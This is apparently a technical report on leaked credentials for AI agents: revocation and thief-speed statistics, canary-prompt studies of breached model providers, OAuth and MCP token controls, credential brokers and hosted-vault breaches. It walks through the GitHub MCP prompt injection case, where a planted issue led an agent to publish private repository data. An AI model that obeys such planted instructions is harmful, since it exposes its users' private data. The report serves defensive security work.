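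An assistant could still cause some leaks, for example by copying a setup guide that puts keys into configuration files. Measuring this would require comparing similar work by the same developers with and without an assistant, and counting secrets per line of new code. Until then, the gap is a good reason to scan AI-assisted commits carefully, but it is weak evidence about what causes the leaks.

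### Revocation comes early or hardly at all

GitGuardian also retested secrets it had found to be working in earlier years. The share that still worked was 64% for secrets from 2022, 66% for 2023, 70% for 2024 and 77% for 2025.

If GitGuardian found the secrets evenly throughout each year and retested all four groups in January 2026, the 2025 secrets were about half a year old on average when retested. By then, 23% of them had stopped working. If secrets kept failing at that rate, 77% of those still working would survive each further half year. After seven half years, the average age of the 2022 secrets, 16% (0.77⁷) would still work.

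| Year found | Average age at retest | Still valid | Expected at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 0.5 years | 77% | 77% |
| 2024 | 1.5 years | 70% | 46% |
| 2023 | 2.5 years | 66% | 27% |
| 2022 | 3.5 years | 64% | 16% |

The actual shares fall much more slowly. If they described a single group of secrets over time, owners would revoke 23% in the first half year, then 9% of those remaining in the next year, 6% in the year after and 3% in the last. Most owners who revoke a secret would do so early, and revocation would then nearly stop. Some of the early revocations are probably automatic, since some services cancel a key when they learn it is public.

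But these are four different groups of secrets, and they may have been revoked at different rates, because the mix of services changes from year to year and some services make keys easier to replace than others. Following one group over time is a better check, and GitGuardian did this for the secrets from 2022. Nearly 70% of them still worked in January 2025, and just over 64% a year later. About 8% of the remaining secrets therefore stopped working during that year, compared with the 3% suggested by the table. Revocation slows a great deal but continues. At 8% a year, half of the secrets that still work would stop working in about eight more years.

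In the two tests, nearly 70% of the secrets in the 2022 group still worked at an average age of two and a half years, compared with 66% in the 2023 group.

Some owners don't know that their secret is public, and others put off replacing it because the change might break a running program. A new credential may require changes to code, deployment systems and shared settings, according to Help Net Security's *AI frenzy feeds credential chaos, secrets leak through code, tools, and infrastructure*. LiteLLM's leaked master key, for example, still worked four and a half months after the company listed it for revocation.

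If 1,000 API keys leak today and their owners behave like those in the 2025 group, about 770 will still work in six months. One-hour access tokens leaked today will all have expired by tomorrow, even if nobody notices the leak.

### What a validity test misses

A working key can be harmless if it belongs to an empty test account or gives access only to public data, and GitGuardian says that many of the secrets it confirms as valid have little impact. A few may be decoys, which are designed to pass the validity test and which nobody has any reason to revoke. If owners replace their important keys first, the share of dangerous secrets that remain valid could be lower than 64%.

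GitGuardian has no automatic test for 46% of the leaked secrets it considers critical. These include passwords, private keys and tokens for companies' own systems. The survival figures exclude them, and nobody knows whether they last longer than the API keys GitGuardian can test.

Scanners also miss secrets they don't recognize. Meli and colleagues ran their collection through TruffleHog, an open-source scanner that developers used at the time, and it detected only 25% to 29% of the secrets. They left passwords out of their own study because a password can look like any other text.

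Secrets also accumulate outside public code. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of the internal repositories it scanned, compared with 5.6% of public ones. About 28% of the incidents it recorded began entirely outside code repositories, in tools such as Slack and Jira, where people paste credentials while trying to fix urgent problems. Outsiders can't see these secrets until someone breaks in, as happened with the support records in the Drift theft.

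The machines infected by the Shai-Hulud worm held about 42 occurrences of secrets per machine, but these were repeats of about five different secrets. Automated build systems made up 59% of those machines, so the figures don't describe a typical developer's laptop.

### Seconds to minutes

To measure how quickly someone could find a key leaked on GitHub, Meli and colleagues published a known piece of text there once a minute for a day and searched for it each time until it appeared. The median wait was 20 seconds, and the longest was a little over four minutes. An owner who notices a leak immediately may therefore still be too late to hide the key.

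*LLMjacking in the Wild* describes a test in which Entro, a company that sells security for programs' credentials, leaked working Amazon keys with limited permissions to see how soon thieves would find and try them. The first attempt to use a key came after 17 minutes on average, and after nine in the fastest case. In Meli's study, only about 6% of secrets had disappeared from GitHub after an hour, so at that speed thieves would have tried most of them before their owners removed them.

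The newest test measures a shorter interval, from the theft of a key to its first use. In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, the security blogger hrbrmstr (2026) describes results from a small set of decoy servers. In August and September 2026, the servers offered configuration files with canary credentials, which are fake keys that raise an alarm when someone uses them. Over six days, six machines rented from Google's cloud collected just over 50 sets of Amazon credentials. On two of those days, hrbrmstr recorded the time between a theft and the first attempt to run an AI model with the stolen key, and both times it was ten seconds. Amazon refused every attempt because the decoy accounts denied all such requests.

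The thief's program looked specifically for the files where AI coding tools keep their keys. It constantly changed its identification, often posing as the web crawler of a well-known AI company. It then called the cheapest of Amazon's own text models. hrbrmstr interprets this call as a check before reselling the key, a search for cheap computing power, or a way to learn what the key permits.

The ten-second result was measured from when the thief opened the file, so it is little help in estimating how long an exposed file would go unnoticed. It also comes from a few servers and possibly a single operator. But it shows how little time is left once an automated thief has found a key. As hrbrmstr points out, a company that replaces leaked keys every night could leave a thief with a working credential for most of a day.

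Thieves this fast could usually use even a token that expires after an hour. If the token leaks at a random moment in that hour, a thief who tries it 17 minutes later will find it still working about 72% of the time, and one who tries it after ten seconds will almost always succeed. The short lifetime does limit later abuse. Heavy use of one stolen key that Read and McCarthy followed began four days after the first test, and by then a one-hour token would have been useless unless the thief could renew it.

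### Canary keys in two million prompts

Secrets can also leak from the services that run AI models. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes how Dragos, an industrial security company, tested for this. From July to November 2026, Dragos sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained web links and canary credentials that appeared in no other prompt, including working Amazon keys tied to empty accounts. Any use of a link or credential therefore showed Dragos which prompt someone had read.

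Many of these prompts traveled through intermediaries such as OpenRouter, which pass customers' requests on to the companies that run the models. According to *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), a request often passes through more than one intermediary, and each can read the full prompt and response.

*Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Dragos found break-ins at three companies that host models. The earliest dated from mid-July, and none of the companies knew they had been hacked until Dragos told them. In the largest case, the attackers copied every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, including a couple of hundred decoy Amazon keys. They tested some of the keys within hours, looked for more credentials and tried to create their own user accounts. The decoy keys appeared in tens of thousands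 of calls to Amazon's services.

The abuse began within hours rather than ten seconds, probably because these thieves had to search a mass of stolen text for keys, while the decoy servers handed over files made to hold them. The companies were also processing real customers' requests, so Dragos considers it almost certain that the attackers copied those as well. A developer whose agent had sent a GitHub token in a prompt would have had no way of noticing if it was copied.

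Some of the stolen requests carried a "zero data retention" flag, meaning the provider should not store the prompt or response after processing. The flag can keep old prompts out of a stolen archive, but an intruder inside the provider's systems can copy each request as it arrives.

Other leaks required no break-in. Dragos also sent prompts through a marketplace where the cheapest seller handles each request. Sellers could read customers' prompts in their request logs. Some sellers, apparently individuals on home internet connections, tried to log in to test servers that Dragos had set up.

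Some uses of the canaries were not attempts at theft. A Chinese AI laboratory's systems extracted web links from more than half of the prompts that Dragos sent to its model, including about two-thirds of those marked as private. Responding to OpenRouter's announcement of the findings, the AI company MiniMax said that its security monitoring had recorded links from some requests and automatically visited some of them. It turned this off for the routes it had identified, deleted the recorded links and said it had found no other disclosure of prompts or responses to third parties. A visited link shows that some system processed the prompt, but an attempt to log in with a key is much stronger evidence of abuse. Visiting a private link can still be harmful if the address alone gives access to a document.

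The study does not give a leak rate for AI services in general. A couple of hundred keys were stolen from nearly two million prompts, or about one per 10,000, but the thefts were concentrated at a few companies and in short periods, and ordinary customers spread their requests differently. The method also cannot detect a thief who copies prompts but never tries the keys in them, so three is the minimum number of companies breached.

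OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced that the company had removed three providers and withdrawn the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints, each of which is one model offered by one provider. Some of these withdrawals were precautionary, and the findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, told users of three of those models to treat any confidential information they had sent as leaked. It asked them to search their prompts and the models' responses for keys and passwords, and to revoke any they found.

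## Limiting what a stolen credential can do

Thieves can try a leaked credential within seconds, long before its owner revokes it. The damage then depends on the restrictions the issuer set when creating it. The issuer can give the credential a narrow scope and a short lifetime, make it valid for only a single service, and tie it to a private key that only the rightful user holds.

Short lifetimes, restricted destinations and key binding mainly hinder someone who has copied a credential. Only a narrow scope also limits an agent that holds its credential legitimately but follows a stranger's instructions.

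### Scope and the GitHub MCP case

A service compares each request with the token's scopes and refuses anything outside them.

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) first described the attack in which a planted issue led an agent to publish private data. Two researchers at the company, which sells security software for agents, set up a GitHub account with a public repository for a Pac-Man game and several private ones. They connected the account to Claude Desktop through GitHub's official MCP server, then posted an issue in the public repository, as any stranger could. Willison explains in *GitHub MCP Exploited* that the issue was written to look like a suggestion for giving the project's author more recognition.

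The user asked the agent only to look at the public repository's open issues, but the agent opened a public pull request that revealed the user's private projects, salary and plan to move to South America. These were demonstration repositories, so there was no real victim. Claude Desktop asks users to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs says, without giving figures, that many users choose "Always Allow".

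The agent used a valid token from the right machine at the right service, so a short lifetime, a fixed destination and key binding would not have helped. The token gave access to every repository the user could reach, and only a token limited to fewer repositories would have prevented the leak.

Invariant Labs recommends a rule, enforceable with the company's own software, that limits an agent to one repository per session. The agent could then work on a private repository in another session without a new token. But the rule blocks legitimate tasks that span two repositories. As published, it also covers only repository tools, so an agent with an email tool could still email the data out.

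GitHub (2025) later began scanning for secrets in MCP tool calls that involve public repositories. Such a scan could keep an API key out of a public pull request, but probably not a salary, which has no recognizable format.

### Lifetime

An issuer can write an expiry time into a signed token, and the service rejects the token after that time. This protects against thieves who find old copies, such as the attacker who found working credentials in Cursor's year-old agent traces.

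A fast thief is harder to stop with short-lived tokens. One who needs only ten seconds, as in the test with decoy servers, could usually use even a one-minute token before it expired.

Expiry also matters because revocation can be slow to take effect. Many services check only a token's signature and dates, not whether the issuer has revoked it, so they keep accepting a revoked token until it expires.

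A thief with a stolen refresh token can keep getting new access tokens, however short their lifetime, so some issuers replace the refresh token after each use. If the thief and the owner both present the same one, the issuer can detect the reuse and cancel the whole series. If the owner has stopped using the program, only the thief presents the token, and the theft may go unnoticed.

### Destination

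A program requesting a token can name the service it needs the token for. The issuer writes that name into the token as its audience, and the service accepts only tokens that carry its own name. Without this check, a malicious MCP server could use a token it received from an agent to access the user's mail server.

Railway lacked a check of this kind. The attacker's credential was meant only for completing builds, but the task scheduler also accepted it and gave the attacker access to customers' secrets.

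Restricting where a credential works doesn't help if the thief wants to attack the service it was issued for. The Salesforce tokens stolen from Drift already worked only at Salesforce, where the thief found the data.

### Binding to a key

A sender-constrained token works only with a private key that the program holds and never sends. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, by Fett, Campbell and colleagues, describes a common way to bind a token to such a key.

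The program creates a public-private key pair, and the issuer puts a fingerprint of the public key into the token. For each request, the program signs a short proof with the private key. The proof contains the request's address and type, the time and a hash of the token. The service checks the signature and these details, then compares the public key's fingerprint with the one in the token.

A token copied from a log, a conversation or a database is then useless by itself. The protection fails if the thief also copies the key. Even if the key is in dedicated hardware, an intruder who controls the program can use the hardware to sign. With brief access, the intruder could prepare proofs with later dates, unless the service requires each proof to include a value it has just supplied.

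### One delegated call, step by step

Suppose the developer's agent has fixed the bug and needs to open a pull request. It calls an MCP server, which calls a repository service. Both accept tokens issued by the same authorization server.

1. The agent program creates a key pair and requests a token for the MCP server. It names that server in a field called a resource indicator, defined in the standard RFC 8707. The developer approves, and the authorization server issues a token tied to the program's key.
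2. The program sends the MCP server the token with a DPoP proof, and the server checks both.
3. The MCP server can't forward this token, because the repository service would reject its audience. It sends the token to the authorization server, proves its own identity, and requests a new token for the repository service. It includes a DPoP proof made with its own key.
4. The authorization server checks the original token and its policy on what this MCP server may obtain. It then issues the new token.
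5. The MCP server presents the new token to the repository service with a fresh proof.

Steps 3 and 4 are a token exchange, which Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define in RFC 8693. The new token might contain these fields:

| Field | Sample value | What the repository service checks |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` (issuer) | login.example | It accepts this issuer, and the signature is valid |
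| `sub` (subject) | developer-17 | This user may work in the repository |
| `act` (actor) | code-mcp-server | This program may act for users |
| `aud` (audience) | repos.example | The token is meant for this service |
| `scope` | pull_requests:write | The request opens a pull request |
| `authorization_details` | Repository "web-shop" | The request concerns this repository |
| `exp` (expiry) | 10:01:00, a minute after issue | The time has not passed |
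| `cnf` (confirmation) | Fingerprint of the MCP server's public key | The proof uses the matching private key |

Scopes are usually short labels that don't identify a particular repository, so the example adds a field from another standard, Rich Authorization Requests. The actor field shows that the MCP server is acting for the developer, which Jones and colleagues call delegation. Under impersonation, the token would identify only the developer, and the repository's logs might not show that a program had made the change.

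Someone who copied this token from a log would also need the MCP server's private key to use it. Even with the key, they would have at most a minute to open pull requests in one repository.

An intruder who controls the MCP server could do much more, because the server receives every user's token and can exchange each one. The policy in step 4 would then limit the damage. The authorization server has an even larger blast radius, since a thief with its signing key could create tokens for any user.

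Token exchange carries some risks. A single request for several scopes at several services covers every scope at every service. If an agent needs to read a calendar and write to a repository, requesting one token for both could also let it write to the calendar, so two requests are safer. If the authorization server doesn't require programs to prove their identity, anyone with a stolen token can exchange it for others. The exchange also leaves the original token valid, and revoking the original doesn't necessarily revoke the new one.

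### Temporary identities instead of stored cloud keys

A program that uses a cloud account often holds a permanent key for it. Workload identity federation replaces that key with a trust rule at the cloud provider. The platform that runs the program gives it a short-lived, signed statement of its identity, which for a build might include the repository and branch it came from. The program sends the statement to the cloud provider, which checks the signature and returns temporary credentials if the details match the customer's rule.

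There is no permanent cloud key on disk to steal or publish by accident. But an intruder inside the running program can request credentials just as the program does, and an overly broad trust rule lets in the wrong programs. An attacker got into Railway's cloud account through such a rule. Ganesan adds that these systems are poorly suited to developers' laptops and have no role for a human approver.

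### Passing on less authority

An agent that delegates work to another agent should be able to pass on only part of its authority, a practice called attenuation. With token exchange, it has to request a narrower token from the authorization server. Macaroons, which Google researchers introduced in 2014, let the holder narrow a token without contacting a server.

The issuer creates a macaroon by using a secret root key to compute a code from the token's identifier. To add a restriction, such as "read only" or "until noon", the holder computes a new code from the old code and the text of the restriction, then passes on the new code without the old one. The next holder can add more restrictions but can't remove the existing ones, because that would require the old code. The service recomputes the chain of codes from the root key and checks every restriction.

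A service can store ordinary API keys as hashes, but it must keep the root key in usable form to check macaroons. A thief who copies the root key can create unrestricted macaroons. Later designs that use public-key signatures avoid this risk because the service needs only a public key to check tokens.

Capability systems, which Hardy favored, allow attenuation too. A program with a capability for a repository can create an intermediary that forwards only read requests, and give another program access only to that intermediary. The first program can later withdraw the access by switching the intermediary off.

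Attenuation ensures that authority never grows as agents pass it on, but the first agent may have broad authority to begin with. A prompt injection could also cause that agent to pass on all the authority it has.

### What MCP requires

The current rules for MCP servers date from July 28, 2026. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) covers the main procedure, and Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) deals with attacks.

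| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Having any authorization at all | Optional |
| Naming the destination server in token requests | Required |
| Rejecting tokens issued for another server | Required |
| Not forwarding a user's token to other services | Required |
| Requesting only the scopes needed | Recommended |
| Short-lived access tokens | Recommended |
| Replacing refresh tokens after use | Required for programs that can't keep a secret, such as desktop apps |
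| Binding tokens to a key | Not in the core rules |

The core rules therefore guarantee only that a token's destination is restricted, and only on servers that use authorization. Even this depends partly on the authorization server. A program must name the destination in its request even if the authorization server doesn't support that field, so it may get back a token without an audience. The MCP server then has to verify in some other way that the token is meant for it, or reject the token.

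The scope rules have a similar weakness. If the server doesn't state which scopes a request needs, the program asks for every scope on the server's published list. That list should contain only the minimum for basic use, but a careless developer might include every scope the server supports.

These rules don't apply to servers that run on the user's machine, which should take their credentials from their environment, where other programs may be able to read them.

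Nobody seems to have counted the servers that comply with the July rules. WorkOS (2026) reports that developers still widely omit the destination field and the audience check, although neither requirement is new. The closest measurement is the study of remote servers in which all 119 testable OAuth servers had at least one flaw, but an OAuth flaw doesn't necessarily break these rules. Compliance would also be a poor measure of safety, because a server with no authorization can comply.

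### Agents that a company manages

In the standard MCP procedure, each employee approves each connection. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026), an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) draft, moves this decision to the company's identity provider, the service that handles staff logins.

After an employee signs in, the agent program sends the identity provider proof of the login and names the service it wants to use. The provider checks company policy and returns a signed grant, possibly with fewer scopes than the program requested. The program presents the grant to the service's authorization server. That server checks that the grant names it as the sole audience and identifies the program presenting it, then issues an access token.

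A stolen grant is useless without the program's own login. Key binding is optional, and a program that requests it has to inspect the grant to see whether the provider added the program's key. Even if the key is there, the authorization server may issue an ordinary bearer token.

*Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, the Model Context Protocol extension that uses these grants, says an administrator can immediately revoke an employee's access to all servers. The identity provider can refuse new grants at once, but access tokens already issued could keep working until they expire, unless the service learns of the revocation some other way. In examples by Parecki and colleagues, the grant lasts five minutes and the resulting access token lasts a day. With those sample values, a stolen token could work for many hours after an employee leaves.

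The Model Context Protocol project has declared the extension stable. Okta was the first identity provider to support it, and Anthropic added it to Claude. Services such as Figma, Linear and Supabase accept it. The benefit depends on the identity provider, the agent program and the service working together. The extension is off by default.

### Drafts on agent identity

Even with these grants, a service may not be able to tell an agent from the person it works for. Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening* points out that the new MCP rules leave out agent identity, delegation and authorization of individual requests.

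Several IETF drafts from 2026 address parts of this problem. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to record an agent and its user in one token. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan et al., 2026) addresses longer chains of actors, because token exchange can list earlier actors but has no common rules for verifying the list. Ganesan's survey of related work includes two more drafts, AIMS and AAuth. AIMS treats agents like other automated programs and combines existing standards to identify them. AAuth gives each agent its own key for signing every request.

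The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has also begun a project on the identity and authorization of software and AI agents, starting with a concept paper. Recording an agent's identity lets a service apply stricter rules to agents than to people, and revoke an agent's access without locking out its user, but doesn't by itself reduce the agent's permissions.

### The Agent Authenticator proposal

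Ganesan's design, published in November 2026, adapts passkeys for agents. A passkey is a private key that a phone or computer uses to log a person in to one website, and the person has to confirm each login. An unattended agent has no one to confirm its logins, so a separate program, the Agent Authenticator, keeps a different key for each service in security hardware and signs for the agent.

The user first approves a mandate with an ordinary passkey. The mandate lists the services the agent may use, the actions it may take, an expiry time, and any actions that need fresh approval. When the agent connects to a service, the software that runs the agent reads the service's address from the live connection, so a misled model can't obtain a signature for a different address. The Authenticator checks the mandate and signs. The service then checks the signature and mandate itself and issues a short-lived,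 DPoP-bound token.

Before a risky action, such as publishing a package, the user sees a description of it on a phone and approves only that action. Services could also require a minimum level of protection for the agent's keys. An agent may pass on only part of its mandate to another agent.

Ganesan expects the design to contain the GitHub MCP attack, because the mandate would limit the agent to named repositories. That protection depends on which repositories the user names, and a developer who lists every one to save time would be as exposed as before.

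The proposal has no full implementation yet, and Ganesan describes the predicted outcomes as qualitative judgments. Malicious code on the user's machine couldn't copy the hardware keys, but it could send the Authenticator something to sign. The Authenticator would reject requests from programs it didn't start, but most desktop operating systems can't prove which program sent a request, and an intruder with administrator rights could defeat the check.

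### Objections to fine-grained permission

Narrow permissions can mean more requests for approval. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry group that hosts MCP, warns that people who receive constant requests start approving them blindly. It cites no data, but the 93% approval rate for one coding agent's prompts is consistent with the warning. Ganesan proposes requiring approval only for a few dangerous actions, but acknowledges that it would take user studies to show whether people read even those requests carefully.

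With company-managed authorization, an administrator decides once for everyone, which removes the separate prompts. The administrator probably considers the decision more carefully than a busy employee would, but a mistake affects the whole staff. The extension also connects an employee's agent to all permitted servers at first login, so an agent may have access to a dozen services when its user would have connected two.

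Permissions are also hard to set in advance for a task that changes along the way. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that agents may need more privileges as new information becomes available, and Kim and colleagues describe a general trade-off between an agent's flexibility and its security. MCP handles this by starting with few permissions. When a request needs more, the server refuses it and lists the missing scopes, and the program asks the user to approve a new token.

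Requesting scopes as they are needed works for many tasks, but permissions accumulate because the program requests the new scopes together with those it already had. An agent that began by reading issues may later be able to change code as well. A prompt injection can also cause the agent to request more access, and the user's approval may then be the only barrier. Starting each task with a fresh, narrow token would prevent the buildup, but users would have to approve more requests.

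Some services offer only keys that give access to a whole account. The owner can sometimes create a separate account for the agent and share with that account only what the agent needs, such as one calendar. Otherwise, a credential broker can hold the key and allow only certain requests from the agent. This limits what the agent can do, but an intruder who takes the key from the broker still gets the whole account.

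## Keeping secrets away from the agent and customers apart from each other

A credential broker makes authenticated calls on an agent's behalf, so the agent can use an account without holding the account's key. An attacker who takes over the agent then has no key to copy. But the broker holds the keys for every agent it serves. In May 2026, attackers broke into a broker with well over a million connections to users' accounts.

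### One call through a broker

*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) describes a broker that runs on the same machine as the agent. For example, the developer's agent could use it to open a pull request.

1. The agent program connects to the broker. The broker asks the operating system which process is calling, so another program can't just claim to be the agent, and opens a session.
2. The agent names the action it wants and the secret that the action needs, without seeing the secret. Here it asks to send requests to a single address at the repository service, the one for the "web-shop" project's pull requests.
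3. The broker checks its policy and grants the request, refuses it or asks a person. If it grants the request, the agent receives a handle, a reference that works only in this session and for a limited time and number of calls.
4. The agent sends the handle with the text of the pull request. A sequence number, a one-time value and a timestamp prevent anyone from recording the message and sending it again.
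5. The broker checks the address, size and structure of the request, and rejects it if the agent has added login details of its own. Only then does it insert the token and make the call.
6. The broker removes any credentials from the reply, returns the rest to the agent and records the call in a log that reveals later tampering.

The handle is close to the capabilities that Hardy favored.

For logins to servers over SSH, the broker runs the command itself. Many developers instead use a helper program that holds the key and signs whatever other programs send it. An agent with access to such a helper can't copy the key, but it can log in to any server that accepts that key. CapSeal allows only commands that fit an approved template. It also compares the server's public key with one recorded in advance, so an impostor server with the right name fails the check.

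### Tool servers, proxies and vaults

An ordinary tool server can act as a broker by holding the key and offering the agent a few functions. The agent can't delete a repository if no function does that. *Security boundaries in agentic architectures* (Ubl and Arora, 2026) recommends making such tools as narrow as possible. An agent that helps one customer should get a tool fixed to that customer's data. If the tool instead accepts a customer number, a planted instruction can make the agent supply a different customer's number.

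However, somebody has to write each tool, and many tool servers store their keys carelessly. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) explains that many outside services don't support OAuth, so users give MCP servers long-lived API keys, which often end up in insecure configuration files. If the server runs under the same account as the agent, the agent may be able to open that file, and then the server doesn't protect the keys from being copied.

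An outbound proxy requires fewer changes. The agent's code runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and its requests leave through a proxy outside it. In Docker's version, the code has a dummy value in place of the key and sends its requests as usual, and the proxy writes the real key into the header. E2B's proxy looks up the current value of the secret for every matching request, so an owner can replace a leaked key without restarting the sandbox. Vercel lets operators change the rules while a sandbox is running. They can supply a GitHub token during setup to copy a repository, then withdraw it before any untrusted code runs.

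The proxy has to decrypt an encrypted request before it can add a header. Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026) lists this interception as a feature, but it would also let an intruder in the proxy read the traffic as well as the keys. Proxy rules also tend to be coarse. A rule that adds a token to every GitHub request adds it whether the request reads an issue or deletes a repository. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a system for health care, places a proxy beside each agent and limits the destinations, size and rate of the agent's requests. A rate limit slows bulk theft but doesn't stop a single harmful request.

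A hosted token vault stores and renews many users' OAuth tokens on a company's servers, so developers don't have to build a login process for hundreds of services. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes one for agents that run on Anthropic's platform. When the model calls an MCP tool, a proxy receives a token that identifies the session, fetches the user's credential from the vault and calls the outside service. Neither the model nor the program that runs it receives the credential.

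Anthropic handles Git repositories differently. During setup, it copies the repository into the sandbox using the repository's access token and puts the token in the copy's connection settings, so code in the sandbox can send changes without the agent handling the token. Anthropic doesn't explain what prevents other code in the sandbox from reading those settings.

Some hosted services put credentials in the same environment as the code that runs. Pipedream connects agents to more than 3,000 services and loads OAuth grants into a temporary virtual machine for each workflow, according to Adversa AI's *Pipedream Agent Security Risks*. Separate machines help isolate workflows from each other, but a malicious package in one machine might still be able to read the grants loaded there.

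### What the tests measured

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* reports two experiments that Corvic staff ran on the company's own vault on September 27, 2026. In each, code in a sandbox could use one connection through the vault, either to GitHub or to FRED, an economic database run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The researchers scored 16 checks against expected results they had set in advance.

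The call to GitHub succeeded even though the code had no token. The code found no credential in the sandbox's 20 environment variables, in 12 common file locations or in the headers of its own requests. The researchers also called three services that send back whatever they receive, and none returned a token. Two internal addresses where cloud servers can normally obtain credentials did not respond. All 16 checks gave the expected security result.

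The researchers found no secrets in the places they looked, but they did not examine the model's conversation or audit the logs, and their search could have missed credentials in unfamiliar formats. They ran no comparison without the vault, did not repeat the trials and did not measure how much the vault slowed each call. They also did not test isolation between tenants, key management, redirected requests or hostile destinations, and they planted no instructions to mislead an agent. The basic mechanism worked in one configuration, but the experiments don't establish how it performs under attack.

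The FRED connection failed because the vault put the key in a header, while FRED expects it in the web address. The paper treats this as a configuration error with a secure outcome. The failure also makes the experiment's other results harder to interpret. Without a successful login, the missing key might mean either that the vault was withholding it from the wrong destinations or that it was not adding it to any request. The GitHub experiment does not have this ambiguity.

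Jin and colleagues compared their broker, CapSeal, with direct access. Over HTTP, two systems without the broker revealed the API key in every trial in which they were asked for it, and CapSeal never did. Over SSH, no system revealed a key. The trials used scripted prompts, so the 100% rate over HTTP does not predict how often a model would reveal a key in normal use.

No system made an unauthorized call either, with or without the broker, so the experiment provides no evidence that CapSeal reduces misuse. Its margin of error corresponds to about 100 trials per scenario, and a true failure rate of up to 3.7% would be consistent with seeing none.

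The broker added very little delay. In 500 measured calls of each type, the median rose from 0.160 to 0.309 milliseconds for HTTP and from 7.470 to 7.678 milliseconds for SSH. But the services were on a local test system, the SSH connection was already open, and the measurements excluded the model's running time. A hosted vault would add a trip across the internet, which could take much longer than the broker's checks.

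### What a misled agent can still do

A broker prevents an agent from copying a key, but the agent can still use it. Ubl and Arora, who work for Vercel and recommend its sandbox, write that their proxy stops code in the sandbox from taking credentials elsewhere, but not from making unexpected calls with them while it runs.

The broker can become a confused deputy. In the GitHub MCP attack, if a broker's policy had allowed the agent to read the private repositories and open public pull requests, the broker would have inserted the token into every request. It could have stopped the leak only by restricting the agent to the public repository or by recognizing the private data in the pull request.

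Corvic's staff scored several threats from 1 to 25 before and after adding a vault. The score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but indirect prompt injection fell only to 12, and a connection with excessive permissions went from 20 to 15. These are rough judgments by people who sell the vault. The small reduction for excessive permissions makes sense, though, because storing a token in a vault doesn't remove its permission to delete a repository.

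Anthropic considered giving its agents narrower tokens but concluded that this relies on assumptions about what a model can't do with limited access, which may fail as models improve. It therefore stored the tokens outside the sandbox, where the agent can't reach them. Those doubts are a good reason not to rely on scope alone, but scope still matters because the agent can ask the proxy for anything the stored token permits.

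Replies can also expose secrets to the agent. A broker can recognize and remove the token it has just inserted. But if the agent needs to read a mailbox, the broker has to return the messages, and simple pattern matching won't catch every secret in them.

The broker helps most after the owner regains control of the agent, because disconnecting the agent from the broker ends an intruder's access. The owner may still have to undo some harmful actions. The broker also prevents the most common fault Chen and colleagues found in agent skills, debugging lines that print tokens, because the code never receives the tokens.

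### How hosted services have failed

Composio connects agents to outside services and stores the credentials for those connections. In May 2026, attackers got into an internal AI tool that monitored Composio's systems and reported failed connections. According to Composio (2026), the attackers used this tool to gain more access to the systems that automatically repair connections, and eventually ran their own code where Composio carries out customers' tool calls. The stored tokens have to be usable there, so encrypting them in the database would have offered limited protection.

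Composio lists 5,042 leaked connections, including 5,001 to GitHub and some internal test accounts. It says these are about 0.3% of active connections, which implies a total of roughly 1.7 million. The share might be small because of good isolation, but the attackers may have mainly wanted GitHub tokens. Composio doesn't explain why the theft stopped there, and says the wider impact is unknown.

The list probably understates what was at risk. The attackers also likely had access to a cache with 5,241 API keys that customers use to call Composio. One customer's key might give access to the accounts of many people who use that customer's product. Before the incident, Composio's interface could return a connected account's access token if masking was off. Composio now always hides these tokens.

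Customers lost service as well as security because of the failure. Composio deleted every API key created before a cutoff on May 22, so products stopped working until their developers installed new keys. According to its *Composio Security Incident* (2026), Hyperagent disabled all its Composio connections, although it had no confirmation that anyone had misused its users' tokens.

Mintlify, which makes software for documentation websites, had used Composio for only some of its connections. Pingoru's *Mintlify incident* (2026), a copy of Mintlify's status notices, says the company managed its GitHub and GitLab connections in-house and never exposed them to Composio. Since almost all the stolen connections were to GitHub, keeping these separate may have protected the ones the attackers wanted most. Mintlify disabled the affected features and found no sign of a compromise in its own systems.

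A configuration bug at Smithery, which hosts MCP servers for other developers, exposed files from a machine that built customers' servers. The files included a token for Smithery's account at the hosting company Fly.io. SC Media reports that the token could control more than 3,000 apps, most of them MCP servers. According to GitGuardian's *Breaking MCP server hosting*, an attacker could have taken secrets belonging to potentially thousands of customers. GitGuardian reported the problem on June 13, 2025, and Smithery fixed it within two days. There was no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

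The newest case involves Voiceflow, a platform for building chat and voice agents. On December 4, 2026, it announced that an intruder had exported customers' project information, which might include API credentials and other secrets, according to Pingoru's *Important Security Incident Notification* (2026). The notice doesn't give the cause or the number of customers affected. Voiceflow was still investigating whether the intruder had also accessed conversations.

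These incidents are evidence against storing many customers' credentials together, but not against using brokers. CapSeal runs on the user's machine, so a successful attack on one installation need not expose anyone else. It assumes that the intruder doesn't have administrator control of that machine, and a hosted service may well be better at keeping intruders from gaining such control. No figures from these companies show whether a hosted vault loses fewer credentials over time than the configuration files it replaces. A local broker avoids concentrating credentials, but it has to be running whenever the agent works, and developers still have to set up a login for each service.

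### How to divide the store

A platform should first remove any readable secret it doesn't need. In November 2026 an intruder at Apify, a web automation platform, used a compromised credential to obtain account credentials and enter related accounts. Apify then began storing its API tokens only as hashes, according to its *Security incident* (2026). A broker can't store only hashes of the credentials it presents to other services, so it has to protect and divide those credentials.

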